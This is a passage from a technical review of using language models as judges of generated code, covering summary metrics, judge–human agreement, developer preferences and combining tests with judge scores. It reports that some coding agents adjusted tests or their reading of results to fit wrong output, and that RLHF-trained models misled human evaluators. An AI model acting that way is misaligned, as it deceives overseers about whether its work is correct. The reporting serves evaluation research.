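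GPT-4o identified that the translation had replaced the formula and gave it 3 out of 5, close to the raters' average of 3.25. It missed that the new range includes 1,000,000, whereas the original stops at 999,999. The score is a success by the standard of agreement with people, but the translation doesn't do what the original does. Comparing the two programs' outputs would almost certainly have revealed this at once. A faithful translation with clumsy names could also receive a 3.

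The judge also mixes the two criteria in its reasons. It gave 3 for readability and idiomatic usage partly because `random.randint` doesn't reproduce the original calculation. But calling `random.randint` is idiomatic Python, and the judge had already penalised the change in behaviour by giving 2 for consistency.

Wang and colleagues also had the judges compare pairs of responses and answer "first", "second" or "draw". They counted a pair as a draw if the two responses' average human scores differed by less than half a point. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The highest accuracies were 65.3% on translation (BatchEval), 54.7% on generation (G-Eval) and 42.0% on summarization (Prometheus, a model trained as a judge).

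They conclude that pairwise judges are inconsistent. BatchEval, for example, chose the same response in only 21.3% of translation pairs when the order was swapped. But that figure is incompatible with BatchEval's accuracy, which is above the maximum that this consistency allows. If a judge changes its choice when the order changes, at most one of its two verdicts can be right, so accuracy can't exceed (1 + 0.213) / 2, or 60.7%. GPT-4o and G-Eval also exceed this limit on translation.

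Perhaps the published figure counts how often the judge gave the same answer, such as "first", in both orders. A low value would then be a good sign. This would also explain why Llama 2, which was barely better than guessing, had the highest figure, 78.7%. Either way, these results don't establish that the larger judges were inconsistent, although their accuracy was modest.

### What a good summary contains

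A summary can fail by leaving something out or by including something false. Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026) define a measure for each in *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, which concerns written descriptions of database code:

coverage = relevant facts about the code that the text states / all relevant facts

faithfulness = claims in the text that the code supports / all claims in the text

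Coverage roughly corresponds to content adequacy, and faithfulness roughly corresponds to consistency. Version B of the earlier Python example uses a `Counter` to find repeated items. Suppose three facts about it are relevant: it returns the items that occur more than once, lists each one once, and keeps them in order of first appearance.

| Summary of version B | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
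| Returns repeated items. | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Returns each repeated item once, in order of first appearance. | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Returns each repeated item once, in ascending order. | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The first summary is true but leaves out the order, which a developer may need to know. The third is as fluent as the second but would mislead readers. A fourth summary could state the three facts and also explain that the function imports `Counter`, counts the items, loops over the counts and builds a list. It would get full marks on both measures but be tedious to read, so conciseness needs its own score.

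Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant. A one-line comment above a function may only need to state the order of the results, but a person rewriting the function in another language also needs to know that it fails on unhashable items.

### Two studies that disagree about summaries

Crupi and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about summaries than Wang and colleagues did. They took the 198 longest functions in CoderEval, half in Java and half in Python. For each function, they collected the original developer's comment and summaries by GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three CodeLlama models. After they discarded empty responses, 1,163 summaries remained. Three people rated each one from 1 to 5 on content adequacy, conciseness, and fluency and understandability.

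The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the three raters, and between GPT-4-turbo and their median rating.

| Criterion | Raters, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Java | Raters, Python | GPT-4-turbo, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo was not far behind the human raters at judging the content adequacy of summaries, especially in Python. It had done much worse at judging whether functions, particularly Python ones, were correct. It ranked the six sources of Java summaries in the same order as the raters, except that it swapped the bottom two, and it showed no sign of favouring its own summaries. GPT-3.5-turbo was much worse, with an alpha of 0.18 for adequacy in Java, and two of the CodeLlama judges gave nearly every Java summary a 4 for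 adequacy.

The low figures for conciseness partly reflect how little the summaries varied. In Java, the average human rating for conciseness was between 4.45 and 4.92 for every source. When nearly every summary deserves a 5, a few disagreements are enough to lower alpha considerably.

The human raters had detailed guidelines. For example, a summary earned a 5 for fluency only if readers could understand it without specific domain knowledge. Adding these guidelines to GPT-4-turbo's prompt lowered its agreement with the raters on all three criteria in both languages.

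So one study found a usable judge of summaries, and the other found judges that did worse than counting shared words. Several differences could contribute to this:

- The judges were different models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. This is unlikely to explain much, since DeepSeek-V2.5 did even worse than GPT-4o on the summaries in the second study.
- The raters had different instructions. Crupi and colleagues' raters scored completeness and conciseness separately, so a long summary could earn full marks for adequacy. Wang and colleagues' raters gave one overall score and expected a short description of the function's purpose.
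- The range of quality may have differed. In Crupi and colleagues' Java set, average adequacy ran from 2.88 for CodeLlama 7B to 4.68 for GPT-4-turbo. It is easier to agree on a ranking when the best and worst are far apart.
- The statistics were different. Alpha normally falls when a judge is consistently too generous, while Pearson's correlation doesn't. This makes the disagreement more puzzling, because the study with the better result used the stricter measure.

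The most important difference is probably the raters' instructions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a summary went through a Java method step by step, including the names of its classes and what it prints in debug mode. The raters gave it an average of 2.75, while GPT-4o gave it 5 and praised it for covering every step. Some weaker judges' scores had slightly negative correlations with the raters' scores, as one would expect if those judges rewarded the detail that people disliked. Crupi and colleagues define adequacy as how far a summary covers everything that a reader could infer from the code, so rewarding detail would help a judge agree with people under that definition.

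ROUGE-L's success also needs qualifying. Wang and colleagues found that many reference summaries in their dataset were wrong, so they chose longer ones and checked each by hand. Their raters, unlike the judges, also saw the reference while scoring. In ordinary projects, references are often poor. Crupi and colleagues' raters gave the developers' Java comments an average of only 2.97 for adequacy, lower than the scores they gave to summaries by four of the five models. A metric that rewards similarity to such comments would penalise a better summary.

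Before recruiting raters, an evaluator can check whether strong judges agree. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement between models helps predict whether one of them can replace a human rater. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which the Spearman correlations between large judges were 0.83 to 0.91 on translation but only 0.32 to 0.79 on summaries. Strong agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge can replace a human, though, since two judges may share a preference for long summaries.

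A judge that worked in one study still needs checking in another. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) used Crupi and colleagues' three criteria with a newer judge, GPT-5 Mini. Before relying on the judge's scores, the study compared them with human ratings on 200 of its own examples.

### Judges that play a role

CODERPE, which Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?*, is one of the best-known methods for judging code summaries. The prompt gives the judge the role of code reviewer, code author, editor or systems analyst. After seeing four examples with human scores, the judge scores the summary's coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance from 0 to 4.

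Wu and colleagues had 15 people rate 300 summaries of Java methods. When GPT-4 rated the summaries in the role of a code reviewer, its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the average human ratings across four criteria. BERTScore, a metric that compares numerical representations of the words in a summary and a reference summary, reached 0.64. Adding the reference summary to the judge's prompt made almost no difference.

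The choice of role mattered little, since the averages for the four roles ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82. The main results don't include the obvious comparison, a prompt without any role.

The summaries were also unusually easy to rank. They came from five older neural models, one of which described a method as "unmarks one create particular token data data data set for request". A judge can rank that below a grammatical sentence without understanding the code.

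In one published error, CODERPE gave full marks for consistency to a summary that described a method called `poln` as printing text followed by a newline. The method passes the text to a function called `po` and then calls `pln`. The summary may be right, but `po` and `pln` are defined elsewhere, so the method alone doesn't show whether it is. In another error, CODERPE gave 2 out of 4 to a summary that people considered concise and effective, perhaps for giving too little detail.

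CODERPE's criteria also overlap. Its descriptions of coherence and consistency both cover whether the summary captures the main functionality and logic without adding unrelated content, so separate scores may reflect a single impression. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a Llama 3 judge scored summaries on five criteria. Its rankings on accuracy, adequacy and two other criteria each correlated with the combined ranking at about 0.9, while conciseness correlated at 0.40. Each criterion is part of the combined ranking, which raises all these correlations, but the four similar results suggest that the judge was measuring roughly two qualities.

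### Checking each sentence for false claims

Current models usually write fluent summaries, so it is more important to judge whether the summaries are true. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) had three people examine 300 summaries by language models and classify the factual problems. About 35% of the problems were wrong descriptions of what the code does, and 33% were claims that were unrelated to the code or that nobody could verify from it. Another 15% were wrong types, such as "returns a list" for a function that returns text, and 14% were wrong names.

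Their method, also called ReFEree, first collects the definitions of functions, classes and variables that the code uses from elsewhere in the project. This is the information that CODERPE lacked in the case of `poln`. A judge then checks every sentence of the summary for each of the four kinds of problem. The score is the share of checks that find nothing wrong:

score = checks passed / (4 × number of sentences)

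Bae and colleagues tested this on summaries of 2,055 Python and Java functions, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with human ratings.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| CODERPE | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| G-Eval | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| G-Eval with project information | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| ReFEree without project information | 0.40 | 0.44 |
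| ReFEree | 0.46 | 0.48 |

CODERPE's Spearman correlation was about 0.40 in both languages, roughly half of what Wu and colleagues had reported. The judge was a different model, and the summaries were longer, more fluent and wrong in less obvious ways. On Java, giving G-Eval the project information closed most of its gap to ReFEree, so an evaluator could try that before building a more complicated system.

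The test probably favours ReFEree, because ChatGPT wrote the summaries with instructions to include errors based on the same four categories that ReFEree looks for. Three language models also proposed the ratings before people corrected them, which may have moved the "human" scores closer to model ratings.

The scoring formula ignores omissions, so "Returns repeated items" would get full marks. It also gives serious errors too little weight. In a ten-sentence summary, a single false statement about what the function returns might fail one check out of 40 and leave a score of 0.975. A developer who relies on that statement would find the list of failed checks more useful than the score.

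To find omissions, a judge needs something to compare the summary with. In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026), the judge compares a summary with alternative summaries of the same code and lists missing details and contradictions. A contradiction means at least one summary is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the summaries are right, because the models that wrote them can make the same mistake.

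Grynets and colleagues tested whether judges could detect both omissions and false claims in short descriptions of database code. Of the 247 descriptions in the final test, 190 had a deliberately inserted defect. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected nearly all of the defects but wrongly flagged 21 to 39% of the sound descriptions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound descriptions accepted, was 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.89 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

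A rule that only measured the length of the description reached 0.88. Many of the defects were omissions, which shortened the descriptions, so a length cutoff could identify most of the defective ones without reference to the code. The judges' accuracy on this test therefore doesn't prove that they compared the description with the code, though the result doesn't show that they relied on length either. A better test would match sound and defective descriptions for length.

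Unlike a length rule, the judges can identify the type of defect and quote the passage containing it. Their findings included the right type for 84 to 92% of the defective descriptions, and where the benchmark had marked the relevant text, the quoted passage overlapped with it at least 92% of the time. A reviewer can check a quoted sentence against the code in seconds, but would have to search the whole summary if given only a score of 3 out of 5.

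## Comparing how judges and developers weigh the criteria

A judge choosing the better of two programs has to weigh the criteria against each other. If one program is clearer and the other handles more errors, the choice depends on how much each quality counts, which most prompts don't specify. A judge could therefore assess every criterion well and still choose differently from the developers it stands in for.

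Mittal and colleagues compared 13 judges with developers in code completion, chat, and edits that a developer requests. For each setting, they took about 500 choices that developers had already made and estimated how much various qualities swayed the judges and the developers. Their method, TRACE, is unrelated to the translation benchmark of the same name.

### Where the developers' choices come from

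The completions come from a VS Code extension that shows two suggestions, one above the other (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Copilot Arena*). The developer presses Tab to insert the upper one or Shift+Tab to insert the lower one, or ignores both and keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices in a median of seven seconds, so few users can have tested the code first.

Mittal and colleagues kept only the cases in which the developer chose the lower suggestion, because some people may press Tab without reading both. This precaution is sensible, but it may leave a sample in which the better suggestion was unusually obvious.

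The edits come from a similar extension, which Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built for *EDIT-Bench*. Developers highlight some code, type an instruction and pick one of two edits. They chose the left edit 50.8% of the time, the right one 34.6% and neither 14.6%. If the extension shuffled the edits, as Copilot Arena does, quality can't explain the left side's lead, and about a fifth of the developers who picked an edit would have picked the left one whatever it contained. A judge could predict at most half of those choices from the code, so even a perfect judge would match only about 90% of the developers' picks.

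For chat, Mittal and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They kept single-question coding requests for which both answers contained code in the same language. The two answers typically differ by 123 lines, compared with five for completions and nine for edits, so chat voters have far more differences to weigh.

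### Turning choices into weights

Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4o list differences between the candidates in a sample of pairs to find out what might be influencing people's preferences. Three engineers also explained their preferences on 30 pairs per setting. A language model merged the lists and explanations into ten rubric items for each setting. One item, "explicitness and clarity", would favour `user_count = len(users)` over `uc = len(u)`.

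Another model, GPT-5.1, then compared the two candidates in every pair on each item. It gave −1 if the first was better, 1 if the second was, and 0 if they were equal or if its answer changed with the order. The last step was a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices from these scores. In simplified form:

P(second candidate chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀))

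Each s is a rubric score and each b is its coefficient. A coefficient of 0.7 means being better on that item doubles a candidate's odds of winning, if the other scores stay the same. Mittal and colleagues fitted one regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, then subtracted the developers' coefficients from each judge's. A positive difference means the judge gives the item more weight than developers do.

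### How often judges and developers agree

Each judge compared every pair in both orders. Among pairs where the judge made the same choice in both orders, the best judges agreed with developers 68.1% of the time on completions, 56.1% on edits and 67.4% on chat.

Plain accuracy is much lower, often below 50%, because it counts a pair as wrong if the judge's choice changed with the order. For completions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the developer on 278 pairs, which is 68.1% of the 408 pairs on which it kept its choice and 55.6% of all 500. Random guessing would give a plain accuracy of 25%, as it would under Singhal and colleagues' scoring rule.

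For someone who needs a verdict on every pair, it is fairer to give half credit when the choice changes, because one of the two answers must have been right. The table also includes this figure, calculated from the published ones.

| Setting | Judge | Consistent pairs out of 500 | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Plain accuracy | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 408 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 64.8% |
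| Completion | GPT-5 | 432 | 62.7% | 54.2% | 61.0% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic 70B | 285 | 56.1% | 32.0% | 53.5% |
| Edits | GPT-5 | 382 | 53.4% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 70B | 181 | 67.4% | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Chat | GPT-5 mini | 439 | 65.6% | 57.6% | 63.7% |

Leaving out the inconsistent pairs makes an often inconsistent judge look better than it is. Atla Selene 1, a model trained as a judge, has the highest accuracy in chat on this measure, but it kept its choice on only 36% of the pairs, and the pairs left out were probably harder. GPT-5 mini is much more useful in practice.

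It's doubtful whether any judge did much better than guessing on edits. Skywork Critic had the highest score of several judges, 56.1%, but some of its lead is probably luck, and with 285 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 62%. Both reward models scored below 50%. The specialised judges struggled partly because they couldn't read long files in full. Skywork Critic's plain accuracy on completions was 49.4% when the whole prompt fitted and 31.8% when Mittal and colleagues had to shorten it.

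Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at predicting test results than at matching developers' judgments. It chose the passing solution in 79.2% of Jiang and colleagues' code-generation pairs. With half credit, it matched developers on 64.8% of completions, 61.8% of chat answers and 52.9% of edits.

But developers' choices are also hard for other people to predict. Annotators who repeated 30 of the choices in each setting agreed with the developers on 70% in chat and 83% in completions. With so few examples, the 95% interval for chat runs from about 52% to 83%, so GPT-5 mini may predict these votes as well as other programmers do. The evidence that judges do worse than people is strongest for completions, where the interval is about 66% to 93%.

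### Which qualities judges overvalue and undervalue

For both completions and edits, the judges gave less weight to clarity than developers did. For completions, they also gave more weight to "functional and logical alignment", meaning that the code matches the expected behaviour. In chat, they gave more weight than developers to explanations of the code and less to domain-specific detail, such as choosing a data structure that suits the user's problem.

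GPT-5's coefficients show how much this can matter. For completions, its coefficient was 0.574 higher than the developers' for functional alignment and 0.500 lower for clarity. Suppose the first candidate is better on functional alignment, the second is clearer, and the developers' regression gives each an even chance. If GPT-5 weighs everything else as developers do, its chance of choosing the second is:

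1 / (1 + e^(0.574 + 0.500)) ≈ 25%

Mittal and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two completions of a method called `stockSpan`. For each day in a list of share prices, the method counts the consecutive days, ending on that day, when the price was no higher than that day's price. For prices of 30, 20, 25 and 40, the answers are 1, 1, 2 and 4. One completion loops over every day, while the other sets the first answer to 1 and starts the loop on the second day.

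GPT-5.1 scored the explicit version higher on clarity and lower on functional alignment. The developer inserted the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred the other version.

The example fits the statistical result, but it also shows a weakness in the scoring. GPT-5.1 gave the explicit version a lower score on functional alignment for adding a special case and straying from the minimal pattern, which are matters of style. If the rest of the loop is the same, both versions give the same answers for any list with at least one price. They could differ on an empty list, which has no first day, but GPT-5.1's explanation doesn't mention this. Nobody ran the completions to score them, so the finding that judges overvalue functional code may partly mean that they prefer code that looks minimal or conventional to another language model.

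GPT-5.1's scores were repeatable, with a correlation of 0.91 between two runs, but both runs could contain the same errors. Comparing a few hundred of its scores with engineers' scores, and its functional scores with the results of executed tests, would be a better check of accuracy.

Some of these differences may also be false alarms. Comparing 13 judges on 30 rubric items takes 390 tests, and a 5% error rate would produce about 20 "significant" differences even if every judge weighed every item as developers do. Mittal and colleagues found 35. The number of false alarms could easily be higher than 20, because their test for individual judges treats the developers' coefficient as exact when it is an estimate from about 500 choices. An error in that coefficient would also shift all 13 judges' comparisons in the same direction.

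The coefficients also depend on how random the choices are. If developers often choose at a glance, all their coefficients shrink towards zero, and a more consistent judge with the same priorities will seem to give every criterion too much weight. This could explain the extra weight on functional alignment and explanations, but not the lower weight on clarity. The finding about clarity in completions is therefore the most convincing. Five judges gave clarity significantly less weight than developers did, and none gave it significantly more.

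Judges also differ from one another in their priorities, so a team can't use an average over judges to decide how to correct its own judge. In edits, DeepSeek-R1's coefficient for clarity was 0.53 lower than the developers', but Skywork Critic's was 0.49 higher.

The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The prompts for completions and chat listed relevance, accuracy and style as criteria, those for edits listed none, and none of the prompts mentioned clarity. Mittal and colleagues suggest adding the rubric items to the prompt, which would show whether the judges can't assess these qualities or just lacked instructions on how much weight to give them.

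A developer may insert whichever completion is closest to what they were about to type, so even a perfect match with developers' choices wouldn't prove that a judge recognises better code.

### When people can run the code before voting

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges predict users' votes better when they see a program's output as well as its code. The votes come from a website that runs two models' programs side by side and lets users try them before voting. Fifteen judges predicted 4,731 of these votes, with a tie as a third option, first from the code alone and then from the code with its output, which could be text or a screenshot.

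| Judge | Code only | Code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Seeing the code's output helped most judges, although InternVL3-78B became much worse. The seven proprietary judges gained an average of about 15 points on diagrams, 9 on problem solving and 3 on creative coding. The best judge still got a third of the votes wrong. One reason may be that a judge saw only the initial screenshot, whereas a voter could click a button and discover that it did nothing.

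Voters often disagree about which model is better even when the code is run. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), an analysis of the *BigCodeArena* votes, 41% of model pairs were near-ties, meaning that the decisive votes split 60 to 40 or closer, compared with 17.6% for Chatbot Arena. The paper points to readability, maintainability and interface design as qualities that execution doesn't fully capture. But *BigCodeArena* compared only ten leading models, and models of similar ability would also produce more near-ties.

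### Do developers prefer code that passes tests?

Rankings of models by developers' choices can look almost unrelated to rankings by tests. Chi and colleagues report that Copilot Arena's ranking has rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10 with three test-based benchmarks, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes. These figures cover ten models at most, and with nine models, an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one from about −0.6 to 0.7. The benchmarks also contain different tasks from those developers were working on, so the low correlations don't show that developers ignore correctness.

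*EDIT-Bench*, by Chi and colleagues, covers more models and turns some of the developers' requests into 540 problems checked by running tests. The scores of 30 models on these problems had a correlation of only 0.11 with their Chatbot Arena coding ratings. The paper's p-value of 0.01 can't be right, because a correlation this small across 30 models should give a p-value of about 0.56. The result is best read as showing no clear relationship.

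Other evidence suggests that correctness does matter to voters, but alongside other things. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, scored 31 models on executed tests and on checkable instructions, such as a maximum line length. They then compared a weighted average of the two scores with Chatbot Arena's coding ratings:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × test score

On realistic programming tasks, the linear correlation was highest with α at 0.4 and the rank correlation with α at 0.7. Because these values differ, neither should be treated as the weight that developers put on following instructions. On contest problems, tests alone predicted the ratings better than instruction following alone. Choosing α to maximise the correlation guarantees that the combination does at least as well as either score alone, so the result needs checking on new models.

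METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, and many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. A developer who rejects passing code may therefore have found a bug that the tests missed.

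Figures are hard to find for the opposite case, in which developers prefer code that fails its tests to code that passes. The closest come from *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation* (2022), in which programmers rated how useful generated code would be. They found 90 of the 213 failing programs (42%) at least somewhat useful, compared with 75 of the 77 passing ones (97%). But they rated each program separately, and someone who finds a failing program useful may still prefer one that passes.

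In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers chose between answers from ChatGPT and the programming forum Stack Overflow. Their choices showed no relationship to how correct they had rated ChatGPT's answers, perhaps because both answers were often correct.

Developers can also pick failing code by mistake. Liu and colleagues found that people were mostly better than models at choosing the correct program, but in one case every annotator overlooked a requirement about lower-case letters that all the models detected. Letting people run the code doesn't remove the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They accepted wrong programs more often after the model that wrote them had been trained with human feedback.

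Researchers could use the material behind *EDIT-Bench* to measure directly how often developers choose an edit that fails the tests over one that passes. They would run the benchmark's tests on the two edits each developer saw and count the choices only in pairs where one edit passed and the other failed. The first estimate would be rough, because the benchmark has only 109 original problems and the rest are translations.

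## Combining tests, measurements and judge scores

Most evaluations of generated code need several kinds of evidence, since tests can't assess readability and measuring run time is more reliable than having a judge guess it. It makes sense to start with the checks that depend least on opinion. They filter out programs that aren't worth evaluating further, and they leave the judge to assess only what tests and measurements can't.

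### Five steps in order

| Step | Choices to make | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | Who writes them; whether a program must pass them all; whether a time limit counts | The reference solution fails, or an empty function passes |
| 2. Measure time and memory for programs that pass | Input sizes; the smallest difference that counts | Two runs of one program differ as much as two programs do, or every program ties |
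| 3. Run linters | Which rules the project follows; which warnings rule a program out | A file with known violations produces no warnings |
| 4. Send the judge what remains | Criteria; prompt; whether the judge sees the earlier results | Nearly every program gets the same score, or many answers contain no score |
| 5. Check the judge on a sample that people have labelled | Who labels it; how many programs it contains | People disagree with each other, or the judge does much worse on new labels than on those used to tune its prompt |

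Evaluators check correctness before efficiency, since a program may be fast only because it skips part of the task. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025), which tests models' attempts to speed up real software, classifies a change as implausible if it isn't in the required format, doesn't compile or fails the unit tests.

That leaves the judge to assess mostly readability and the parts of idiomatic style that no rule covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends describing each score level by what the output does and including at least one worked example with a less than perfect score, because judges tend to give high ratings by default.

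The labelled sample should come from the programs that reach the judge. If only programs that pass the tests reach it, they will vary less in quality than the mixed sets in most published studies, so the judge's agreement with people may well be lower than in those studies.

### Who writes the tests

A model that writes good code may write poor tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) evaluated 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1% of its attempts, more than any other model. But only 49.9% of the tests it wrote accepted a correct program and rejected the known wrong ones, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's.

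Six of the models also worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. They submitted 249 programs that failed the benchmark's independent checks. Hamdi and colleagues used judges to find out why the agents' own checks had missed the errors. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each received the task, a record of the agent's work, the submitted code, a correct program and the benchmark's execution results. GPT-6 Astra decided when their labels differed.

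The agent had tested too few situations in 73.1% of cases, making this the most common problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3% of cases the agent had relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that wrong code can also satisfy. In 28.5% the tests contained the same mistake as the code, and in 12.0% the agent had adjusted a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the wrong output.

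The execution results had already shown whether the code worked, so the judges only had to explain the failure. Even so, the three judges chose identical sets of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases. Exact agreement is a strict measure because one case can have several labels, but the low agreement is still a reason to treat the percentages as approximate.

Hamdi and colleagues then had one agent write the code while another wrote tests from the task description, without seeing the source code. The tester also decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, and with the roles reversed, 75 were. The tester had approved every submission, so its approval was wrong 7% of the time in the first arrangement and 12% in the second. Astra alone had been right 82.4% of the time in a single attempt, but the pair could also run code and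 had a much larger budget, so the independent tester may not account for all of the gain.

### Judges that run code

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how much a judge gains from running the code. For 310 competition-level problems, they paired the benchmark's own correct solution with a failing one by GPT-4. Judges that only read the code preferred the correct program in 26 to 42% of pairs. That share rose to about 72% when a code interpreter wrote and ran tests for each program and the judge saw its conclusions before choosing.

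The judges that only read the code scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so missed bugs alone can't explain their results. Findeis and colleagues suspect that these judges preferred the style of GPT-4's code. Part of the improvement from executing the code probably comes from overcoming that preference. Testing the judges on pairs in which one model wrote both programs would show how much execution helps them find bugs.

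Running code can also make a judge less accurate. On easier pairs from HumanEval, judges based on GPT-4-class models were already right more than 97% of the time, and running the code lowered their accuracy by up to nine points, perhaps because execution added noise. All of these judges are old by now, so anyone adding execution to a newer judge should test it both with execution and by reading the code alone.

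He et al. describe several agentic judges, which choose their own steps and tools. Agent-as-a-Judge can open files, trace the dependencies between them and run the code. CodeVisionary also uses linters and unit tests, and has several judges negotiate the final score. SWE-Judge assembles a team of judges with different strategies, such as generating tests or checking whether two patches are equivalent, and combines their scores.

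In a simpler design from the same review, a judge of compiler tests just receives the compiler's messages and the program's output. This is easier to audit because anyone can rerun the program and check what the judge was given. An agentic judge may run different tests on each candidate, so its operator should save the commands and, when comparing programs, run every test on every program.

Hybrid systems assess some criteria with fixed rules and others with a language model. *RUM* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared its hybrid system with human graders on work from a software testing contest with 148 finalists. Agreement on the total score, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for rules alone. The hybrid system cost $0.19 per submission, compared with $7.10 for human grading.

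But on one item, the adequacy of the test cases, agreement was 0.17 when the language model was used and 0.40 with rules alone. Because the total score hides this failure, anyone building a hybrid should compare the judge with the rules item by item and keep the rule wherever the judge does worse. Repeated grading also changed the total by 4.8 points on average, while scores for the items that used only rules never changed.

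### One prompt or one evaluator per criterion

When several criteria remain for the judge, one prompt can cover them all or each can have its own. *AIME* (Patel, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in a system where GPT-4o wrote code, criticised it and revised it over ten rounds. In one version, a single evaluator covered syntax, logic, correctness, readability, run time and redundancy. In the other, six evaluators each covered one of these criteria, with a sixth of the single evaluator's output length, and the system combined their comments. Neither version received any test results.

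On 39 hard LeetCode problems, the single evaluator reported an error in 29 to 38% of the rounds in which the code failed a test, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. The six separate evaluators together reported one in 90 to 92%. These figures exaggerate the benefit of using six evaluators. Patel and colleagues counted an error as detected if the comments contained any phrase from a list, such as "incorrect" or "flaw", whether or not it referred to the actual bug, and six comments are more likely to contain one. They also looked only at failing code, so an evaluator that reported an error in every program would have scored 100%.

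The effect on the code is better evidence. At the highest randomness setting, the system with six evaluators found a program that passed every test for 82.9% of the problems, compared with 76.1% for the system with one evaluator, a difference of about three problems.

Patel and colleagues also removed the three evaluators for syntax, logic and correctness, and the share of problems solved fell to 65.0%. When they gave the remaining three evaluators the test results with an explanation of each failure, the share rose to 83.8%, about the same as with all six evaluators and no test results. In this system, running tests could therefore replace the evaluators meant to find bugs.

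Patel and colleagues measured only error reports and test results, so their experiment doesn't show whether separate prompts make readability scores more accurate. AWS tells users of its prompt optimisation service to merge several rubrics into one judge prompt, but also suggests assessing each dimension independently before giving an overall score. Separate prompts cost more because each has to include the code again. A reasonable compromise is to use one prompt for correctness and another for style, and to split the style prompt further only if that improves agreement on the labelled sample.

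### A weighted total or a pass rule

Averaging the scores for all the criteria can be misleading. Suppose a project needs the running example's function to accept items of any type. Only version A does, because B and C stop with an error on a list of lists. In the table, a program scores 4 for correctness if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. The scores for the other criteria are the same as before.

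| Version | Correctness | Efficiency | Readability | Idiomatic style | Average | With a pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | First |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | Ruled out |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.75 | Ruled out |

B comes first in the average although it doesn't work, because its speed and style outweigh the zero for correctness. If the other three criteria keep equal weights, correctness needs more than a third of the total weight to put A ahead. Other programs would need a different weight. A failing program could get full marks for everything else while a passing one gets none, so correctness needs more than half the total weight to guarantee that a failing program never ranks above a passing one. Excluding programs that fail the tests is a simpler way to guarantee this.

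Partial credit for correctness can also let a wrong program win. If the items are always numbers, C scores 1 for correctness on the earlier scale. It still beats A if readability and idiomatic style together have more than three times the weight of correctness.

Under a pass rule, a single faulty test can exclude a good program. For example, if the project never needs lists of lists, a test that contains one would wrongly exclude B, the best version. Someone should look at programs that fail only one or two tests before discarding them. The rule also works better for deciding whether to merge code than for judging how useful it is, which needs a separate score.

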